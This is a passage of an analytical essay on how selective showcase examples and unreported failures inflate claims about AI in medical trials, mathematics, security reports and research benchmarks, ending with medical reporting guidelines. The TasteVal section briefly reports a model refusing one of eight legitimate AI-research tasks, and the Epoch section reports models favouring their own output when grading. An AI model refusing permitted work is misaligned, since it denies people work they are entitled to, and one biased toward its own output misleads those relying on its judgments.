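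Press material gave a different impression. Lund University listed "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which is accurate for the women in the trial. ecancer went further, writing that AI-supported mammography "reduces" cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. Neither gave the confidence interval. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), a breast radiologist from outside the study also treated the 12% as an established benefit. The European panel was more careful and called the difference nonsignificant.

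The 12% is a difference of 11 women. Two groups of this size would typically differ by about that many even if AI had no effect on interval cancers. The data are also compatible with a reduction of a third, so MASAI didn't show that AI makes no difference to interval cancers either.

ecancer's headline about fewer aggressive and advanced cancers has the same problem. The largest of these differences was in aggressive subtypes, with 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group, or 27% fewer. Chance would produce a gap at least that big more than one time in ten, even if the researchers had looked at no other subgroup. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive.

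The team had also been cautious about its interim results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers reported it only as evidence that detection had not declined. By the end of the trial, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without.

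MASAI used one AI system, Transpara version 1.7, and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. On archived Norwegian scans, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so an upgrade might not prevent many more of them.

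### Chatbots and the public

Patients who consult a chatbot have no medical training to help them judge its answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Oxford, tested whether chatbots help such people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illnesses and emergencies, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario without knowing the intended answers.

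The team randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
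| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better, with odds 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under half of their answers were right. When choosing what to do, all the groups were right about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

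In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. This helps explain why the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full text, but in only about 69% of conversations.

Even more information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

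The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues call this an extreme case, so it is a showcase example against AI, but their main results don't depend on it.

They also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the participant. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real ones, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. In Microsoft's contest for MAI-DxO, a language model supplied facts about the patient on request, so the contest also avoided the difficulty of working with real patients.

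Doctors can also fail to get the full benefit of a good model. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed experiments that included an AI-only group and found that clinicians working with a language model didn't always beat the model alone.

Critics have exaggerated the Oxford result. In *AI medical chatbots*, a column in The BMJ, Salisbury (2026) wrote that chatbots dealing with real people "arrive at the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases". That figure is for the participants' final answers, and the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often. She also described the 43% success rate in choosing what to do as alarmingly low, without mentioning that people without a chatbot did no better. But she was right to question whether the humans had failed, because a good doctor asks for the details that a patient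 leaves out, and a medical chatbot should too.

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so it tested models that are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether real users would benefit. A model that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation might fix much of the problem.

The participants weren't ill, and the scenarios covered common conditions. Bean and colleagues note that rare conditions might give different results. Their findings are therefore better evidence about people deciding whether to see a doctor about a new symptom than about patients such as Phoebe Tesoriere, who used ChatGPT after years without a correct diagnosis. The findings don't contradict those patients' stories.

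### An AI stethoscope

Doctors don't always use the AI that researchers give them. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive AI stethoscopes or continue as usual. The device records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds, and its software checks for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease.

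The primary outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses among all registered patients. The rate in practices with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in practices without it, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02, so the stethoscopes did not significantly increase detection. They also didn't change how many patients were diagnosed in the community rather than after an emergency admission to hospital. Both outcomes were specified in advance in the TRICORDER protocol.

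The stethoscope's maker presented the trial as a success. Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) leaves out the primary outcome but reports that, among patients examined with the device, detection rose 2.3 times for heart failure, 3.5 times for atrial fibrillation and 1.9 times for valve disease.

Hinze explains in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that Eko Health's figures compare patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope to similar patients in the control practices. This comparison isn't randomised, because doctors decided whom to examine and were presumably more likely to use the device when they suspected heart disease. Matching patients on their medical records can't fully correct for this, because records may not show how ill someone looked.

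The randomised comparison avoids this problem by including every patient in the practices assigned to the stethoscope, whether or not a doctor used it on them. This intention-to-treat analysis can make a useful device look useless if few doctors use it. The 96 practices had 701,933 patients and examined only 12,725 of them with the stethoscope. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently after 12 months.

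In the Imperial College London article *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf gives low use as the main reason for the result, but this may not be the whole explanation. If 1% of the examined patients would have received a heart failure diagnosis anyway, multiplying that by 2.3 would add about 170 diagnoses. The practices recorded 1,342 in total, so their rate would have risen by about 14%, whereas the confidence interval makes a rise of more than 2% unlikely. The 1% is a guess, and with a much lower figure the extra diagnoses would be too few to notice. But most of these patients probably had symptoms such as breathlessness, so some of the apparent benefit probably reflects whom doctors chose to examine.

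The British Heart Foundation also reports that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. That may be acceptable for patients with symptoms, because a blood test or heart scan can confirm or rule out the condition.

Other trials of AI for heart disease have succeeded. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a 2021 trial with 22,641 patients in which AI checked electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a weak heartbeat. Doctors with AI diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors without it, and didn't order significantly more heart scans. In a Nigerian trial described in *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, an AI stethoscope doubled detection of a pregnancy-related heart muscle disease. The electrocardiogram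 trial may have done better than TRICORDER partly because the AI analysed a test doctors had already ordered, so they didn't need to change their routine.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), of Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Devex reports the headline results, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, and says that *Time* magazine covered the study.

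Fewer errors should lead to healthier patients, but trials need to test that separately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that didn't clear up. Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool helped patients.

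The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions because the groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like the first, the AI group would have more failures overall even if its patients did better within each clinic. The adjusted figure is probably the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect of between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

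The best results were in a secondary outcome. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged that officers with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this in its headline and notes just below that there was no significant effect on patients. But the panel graded written notes, and a tool that prompts officers to fill gaps in their notes can improve the notes without changing the patient's care. The AI made no significant difference to whether officers used antibiotics correctly or to how many cases of high blood pressure they diagnosed.

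The officers also ignored much of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases and partly followed it in 573.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* opens with a showcase example from the same clinics. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard an unusual sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. The article then reports, unlike many built around such a case, that the trial found no evidence of better outcomes for patients.

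The story and the trial result can both be right. If Njeri had sent the boy home and his cold had cleared up, a 14-day study might have recorded a successful treatment. Detecting benefits that are rare or slow to appear takes a much larger trial. Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the study, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures.

### Which trials get published

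A published trial can itself be a showcase example if researchers publish only the successful ones. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. The primary outcome favoured AI in 70 of them (81%).

Few of these trials tested whether AI beats doctors, as only eight compared AI alone with clinicians. The AI did significantly better in three, was non-inferior in three, did significantly worse in one and showed no significant difference in the other. Another 58 trials compared clinicians with and without AI.

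The trials were also small and concentrated in a few places. The median trial had 359 patients, and 54 of the 86 trials ran at a single site. In gastroenterology, which had the most trials, four groups ran 24 of the 37. A hospital that volunteers to test AI may have unusually keen staff, so its results may not apply to other hospitals. Only 12 of the 63 trials published since 2021 cited the reporting checklist for AI trials. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes of Artificial Intelligence-Based Digital Health Tools*, a 2026 review, cites a separate analysis of 39 trials in which 77% favoured AI but only about a fifth had a low risk of bias.

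*Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) looked at 74 randomised trials of AI that had finished before 2021. Only 27 had disclosed results in a journal or on ClinicalTrials.gov within three years. The true number may be higher, because the search could miss papers that left out the trial's registration number. Disclosure was also low in a Spanish study the paper cites, where 31% of clinical trials of all kinds had published results within three years.

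Counting unpublished trials could greatly change the share that favour AI. If half of the 74 trials had favoured AI, and researchers had published 22 of those 37 but only 5 of the other 37, then 81% of the 27 published trials would favour AI, the same share that Han and colleagues found. If publication didn't depend on the results, 81% would be a fair estimate for all the trials. The published trials alone can't show which case is closer to the truth.

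Researchers can also choose a favourable outcome after seeing the data. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes and the AI has no effect on any of them, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will significantly favour the AI. In Han and colleagues' review, eight of the 16 trials that failed on their primary outcome reported a significant improvement in a secondary one. Some of those improvements may be real, but they are weaker evidence than an improvement in the primary outcome would be.

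Changing the primary outcome is common across medical research. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 27 studies, the median of which found a mismatch between registered and published outcomes in 31% of trials. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major mismatch in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver disease. In 13 of them, the researchers promoted a secondary outcome to primary. Others changed when they measured the outcome or left out the original one. These weren't specifically AI trials, but AI trials are most common in gastroenterology.

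Larger trials seem more likely to be published. In Maru and colleagues' wider sample of 357 completed trials, researchers published 31% of those with more than 1,000 participants within three years, compared with 17% of the smaller ones. Few trials of any size have yet tested language models. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 clinical studies of these models published between January 2022 and September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials using real patients' data. With so few trials, a handful of unpublished failures could make the models look much more useful than they are.

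## Mathematics, software and research tasks

Luck and unpublished failures can distort the record of medical trials, but they don't affect whether a mathematical proof is correct. However, companies also present proofs as evidence of their systems' general capability, and failed attempts matter as much to that claim as they do in medicine.

### VP ≠ VNP

Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, settling a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities that look almost identical, the determinant and the permanent. For a square grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On a larger grid, both add up the same very long list of products, and only the signs differ.

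The signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can calculate it quickly even for a large grid. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked whether the permanent has a shortcut too. Roughly, a formula is in the class VP if the number of additions and multiplications a computer needs to evaluate it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the width of the grid. VNP is a larger class, and the permanent is among its hardest members.

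Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, ignoring a constant in the exponent. This eventually exceeds any fixed power n^c = 2^(c log n), because (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n, so the permanent is outside VP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls the result the field's most important of the year so far.

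Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms, checked Anthropic's version. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes an earlier success, on a geometry problem, as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to mathematics. Such results don't show how often the systems succeed or at what cost.

The mathematician Terence Tao has repeatedly asked for that information. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He adds in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how close the answer was to published work.

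### Ten problems that were already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand unsolved problems when he died in 1996, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists them. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the solutions were already in the literature. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

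A month later, in OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke described the same work as "locating previously published solutions to 10 problems". This is useful because, as they note, mathematicians have wasted effort on Erdős problems that someone had already solved, and the website then listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. But the ten finds were evidence that GPT-5 could find published solutions, not that it could prove theorems.

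### Google's 700 attempts

Google DeepMind then ran a system called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site marked as open in early December 2025 (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). On Tao's advice, the researchers reported the full counts prominently.

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered possibly correct | 212 |
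| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and answering the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New, as far as the team could tell | 5 |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers were not useful because they solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Of the 13 useful ones, eight were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these solutions there and derived the other three, or possibly reproduced them from its training data. Only two of the five new answers solved a whole problem.

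AI produced something new for five Erdős problems, 0.7% of the total, and Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five results deserved a research paper by itself. A press release could still have said accurately that AI had resolved 13 open Erdős problems, or that almost a third of its graded answers were correct.

Checking for earlier solutions took longer than checking the mathematics. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) now reports four. One of the three rediscovered answers matched a question from a 2012 Chinese contest for school students. Another appeared as a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that they had answered Erdős's question. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new or answers the intended question.

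Nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's checker rejected, because the team didn't have enough experts. These counts may therefore leave out some correct answers.

Since then AI has solved much harder Erdős problems, including the geometry problem that Epoch AI cited. Volunteers record such work on a public wiki, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the wiki lists only what people report. Although the wiki can show that successes are becoming more common or more impressive, it can't be used to calculate a success rate, because people who try a problem and make no progress have little reason to add an entry.

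### Problems fixed in advance

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids both old solutions and unreported failures. Each round has ten research problems that the contributors have solved but never posted online. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could enter, and the organisers couldn't verify how much people had helped the AI. OpenAI judged that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. Its experts had also believed its proof for another problem, which no computer had checked, but the company withdrew that claim after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

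For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty experts refereed the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This result is impressive, but it combines the best work of four systems. If each system had solved a different few of the seven, someone using only one would have got far fewer passing answers.

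Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, took another approach in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They fixed a list of 68 conjectures, still open in August 2026, that Bloom considered the most interesting and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and Lean checked the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

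Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, probably the oldest of his problems still open. This would have made the best headline of the three, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score and reported it separately, among further attempts that didn't follow the main test's rules. They had set the budget using another model's prices, and at Astra's real prices the solution cost $405.

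Those further attempts show how much luck was involved. Astra solved one of the two scored problems in all six of its completed attempts and the other in all four. It disproved the 1931 conjecture in two of four attempts and solved two more problems in one of three attempts each. It failed all 172 attempts at 56 others, so for most of the problems, trying a few more times made no difference. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems.

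### What a solution costs

Astra's whole run cost roughly $20,000 including failures, or about $10,000 for each of its two scored solutions. The solutions themselves cost $218 and $247, so an announcement could truthfully have said that AI had solved two important open problems for $465. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. This may still be cheap for results that, in Bloom's judgement, would each merit a paper in a leading journal.

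OpenAI has published a figure of the first kind. In August 2026 it released solutions to ten open problems, found by an internal version of Astra. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that the company put the token cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per problem, close to the cost of the successful attempts in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, an expert objected that the company hadn't mentioned the cost of earlier failures or the problems it had tried without success.

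OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, a success rate of about 9%. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which partly answers the question about human help. Fortnow noted the low success rate in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), but still expected to always remember the day because the release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem in his field.

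| Exercise | Problems | How people chose them | Solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Aletheia | 700 | All Erdős problems listed as open | 5, some only in part | 0.7% |
| First Proof, second round | 10 | Already solved, but unpublished | 7, by at least one of four systems | 70% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | The most interesting and difficult still open | 2 | 3% |
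| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | OpenAI's own selection | 372 | 9% |

The success rates differ by a factor of a hundred, but they are not a sound basis for ranking the systems because the exercises used different problems, models and budgets. First Proof's problems all had short solutions that a person had already found. Bloom's list contained the Erdős problems left after AI systems had spent months solving the easier ones.

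The three exercises on open problems excluded any that mathematicians had already solved, so the human score was zero from the start, as it was in the studies of cancers that radiologists had missed. This doesn't matter to someone who wants new theorems, but it means that the success rates can't show whether AI is better at mathematics than people are. The record is also weighted toward problems that interested one mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's questions, and that mathematicians were studying what makes these problems unusual.

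### Software flaws and false reports

Security researchers can also confirm a single success, since an expert can usually reproduce a flaw that an AI system reports in a program. But false reports, which someone has to read, are more common here than wrong proofs that pass Lean.

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan announced that OpenAI's o3 model had found a previously unknown flaw in Linux. He also published the counts that such stories usually omit. He had first tested o3 on a flaw he already knew about, running it 100 times on the relevant code. It found the flaw in 8 runs and made 28 false reports. When he gave it much more code to read, it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Those 100 runs cost about $116, and their output also included a report of the new flaw.

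A system that finds a given flaw in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 100 runs, so repeating the search makes sense if someone is willing to sort through the false reports. Heelan, who knew this code well, had chosen to do that sorting, whereas a volunteer who receives reports from strangers has not.

Daniel Stenberg leads the small team that maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project paid rewards for reports of security flaws. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless text generated by AI. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had identified a real flaw, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. He ended the rewards in January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to submit unchecked reports.

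Stenberg doesn't oppose AI. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible defects he had found with AI tools, and the developers made about 50 fixes as a result, mostly for minor bugs. During 2026 Stenberg reported that good submissions had largely replaced the worthless ones, although the number of reports was now a burden. His 2025 complaints are therefore poor evidence about current tools. They also mixed the software's faults with those of people who forwarded its output unchecked.

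To judge what AI does for a project like curl, a maintainer needs to know the number of reports, the share that were right and the hours spent on the rest. Neither Rogers's list nor the worst of the false reports provides this information. A company that announces only the flaws its system found leaves out the unpaid work other people did to check its false reports.

### The superbug hypothesis

Scientific ideas are harder to check than proofs or software flaws, because confirming one may take years of experiments. In February 2025, the BBC reported that an AI tool had solved in two days a superbug problem that had taken scientists years. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had been studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that the DNA travels inside a virus-like shell and picks up tails from different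 viruses, which let it enter different bacteria.

Penadés put the question to Google's "AI co-scientist", a system that proposes research hypotheses. It gave several hypotheses, with his team's answer at the top. He was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't.

New Scientist later reported that the system had been working with a 2023 paper by Penadés's team, which described how this family of DNA "steals" tails from viruses. The paper contained the central idea but not the full answer, since the team had yet to show that the tails could come from viruses of different species. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

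Combining published findings is part of research, and Penadés thought the suggestion would have saved his team a great deal of time. The BBC's comparison of two days with several years is much less fair, because the scientists had spent much of that time on experiments, which the AI didn't do, and the AI could use their earlier paper. Penadés could also recognise the right hypothesis immediately because he already knew the answer. A scientist who didn't would have had several plausible ideas to test. To judge how often the tool helps, they would need to know how many questions researchers had asked it and how many of its top suggestions held up in experiments.

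### Epoch AI's own work

A test with a fixed set of tasks includes the failures as well as the successes, but someone still has to choose the tasks, the people and the measure of success. Epoch AI published one such test in November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of its employees.

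None of the models met that standard on any task. Yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, so a supporter and a critic could write opposite headlines from the same grades. The zero pass rate matters more to an employer who can use only finished work, but the average may be the better guide if staff will correct drafts anyway, depending on how long the last 18% takes to fix.

The results also depended on which people the models were compared with. On a data centre analysis task, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not of an employee. The choice of tasks also affected how the models compared with each other. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Human grading was probably important, because the models tended to favour their own output over better work by people, and an AI grader with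 the same bias would have given them higher marks.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was designed to measure how well human and AI researchers choose experiments and learn from the results, and the AI won. It used eight new tasks in AI research, such as choosing the text on which to train a language model. The contestants described each experiment, and a separate AI system wrote the code and ran it. Each contestant had 40 hours on one powerful chip.

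Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two per task, and only the best human attempt on each task counted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model twice as efficient as an expert would, for example, reach in 20 hours a score that took the expert 40.

The comparison set Opus 5.5's average over six runs per task against the best expert attempt, which made the contest harder for the AI. Each task had three experts on average, and if their scores were normally distributed, the best of three would typically be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Opus 5.5 would therefore probably have beaten a typical expert by more. Each of its runs cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person, most of which was salary.

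Other choices helped the AI. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data rather than a failure. Scoring everyone on the other seven gives almost the same multiplier, 2.25, but a laboratory that needed all eight tasks would count the refusal against the model. The experts also weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now would, so the test doesn't measure how much an expert would gain by working with it.

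The measure of success affects how fast AI seems to be improving. The best models have doubled their performance about every three months since December 2025 when measured by efficiency, but the doubling time is 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result, regardless of speed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted, and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions had one either, and 72% of them combined existing methods without changing them. A critic who quoted only the AI result as proof that AI can't do creative research would leave out this comparison.

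The tasks were unusually tidy because contestants could score their work quickly and accurately after each experiment. Researchers in a real laboratory often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, and they might have slowed down just as much without them.

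## Reporting standards and advertising rules

On Terence Tao's advice, Google DeepMind published the results of all 700 of its attempts at Erdős problems, though no rule required it to. Medical researchers do have such rules, called reporting guidelines, which are checklists of the details a paper should include. Advertisers must be able to support their claims. These rules would expose many misleading showcase examples if people followed them, but many of the best-known examples appear in places the rules don't cover.

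### Six checklists for medical studies

The table shows what authors have to report under six guidelines, each for a different kind of study.

| Guideline | Kind of study | Choice of cases | Comparator | False alarms and other errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | No separate item | Table of the AI's results against the reference standard; any error analysis |
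| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Criteria for including patients and data | What the control group received | Error analysis, or a reason for not doing one |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use with real patients | How the team recruited patients and users | Optional | Significant errors, with their frequency and causes |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Building or testing language models | Sources of the data | How the team compared the model with people or other models | Measures of the quality of the output |
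| CHART (2025) | Chatbots' health advice | How the team wrote and asked the questions | No separate item | Reference standard; potentially harmful answers |
| CARE (2013) | Single patients | What makes the case unusual | None | Other diagnoses considered; any harm to the patient |

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older checklist for diagnostic tests, adding or changing 18 items. Under STARD-AI, a team that tested its AI only on cancers radiologists had missed would have to explain how it found those patients and whether disease is as common among them as among the people the AI is meant for. The team would also have to report the AI's hits, misses and false alarms.

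But a paper can meet these requirements without showing how doctors did on the same patients. In the invented screening programme, the authors could report all the AI's results without mentioning that the doctor caught 4 of the 9 cancers the AI missed. The item on error analysis applies only "if undertaken", so a team that never examined its AI's mistakes can leave that item out.

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items about AI to the 37 in the general checklist for randomised trials. It requires authors who did no error analysis to justify that. It also requires authors to report the primary outcome, but only in the paper, so Eko Health could leave TRICORDER's primary outcome out of its announcement without breaking the guideline.

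DECIDE-AI covers small-scale use with real patients, such as the first pilot in the Hungarian breast clinics. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, made a comparison group optional because such studies are usually too small to measure benefits reliably. Authors must still describe current standard practice, as the copy of the checklist in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* shows. They must also report how far users agreed with the AI and why users departed from its advice. This is the closest any of the six comes to revealing cases where the human was right and the AI wrong, but someone still has to check who was right in each disagreement.

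Researchers testing a chatbot could ask the same question twenty times, or reword it until the answer was correct, and publish only the best attempt. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025), known as CHART, therefore includes items on how the team developed its prompts, when it asked the questions and how many answers it collected. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, authors should also archive the answers and report potentially harmful ones. CHART doesn't cover randomised trials, so a study like the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues would come under CONSORT-AI.

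CARE, the guideline for case reports in medical journals, requires a timeline and the reasoning behind the diagnosis, which newspaper stories about patients often leave out. But authors choose cases to report because they are unusual, and CARE only requires them to explain what is unusual about the case. Even when a report meets every requirement, readers can't tell how many cases it was chosen from.

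### What authors leave out

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials against CONSORT-AI. The median trial met 90% of the items, but only 20% of trials met the one on stating which version of the AI the researchers had tested. A hospital needs that information to tell whether the product on sale is the one that did well. Only 31% met the item on access to the full protocol, and without the protocol readers will find it harder to notice if the researchers changed their outcome.

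Trials of chatbots and other generative AI have similar gaps. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports and found that 23% fully met the reporting item on the AI's version and 36.5% fully met the one on errors. The earlier review's figure for errors was 77%, but the difference doesn't show that reporting got worse, because Ko and colleagues gave credit only when a report covered every part of an item, while Martindale and colleagues also counted trials to which the item didn't apply.

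Few authors seem to use the checklist. Ten of the 65 trials in the earlier review mentioned using CONSORT-AI, as did 9 of the 74 reports in the later one. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the earlier trials recommended or required it. Trials that used it met a median of 96% of the items, compared with 84% for trials that mentioned no guideline. That could be because the checklist helps or because careful researchers are more likely to use it. The original CONSORT checklist dates from 1996, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* credits it with significantly improving trial reports, so wider use of CONSORT-AI might well help.

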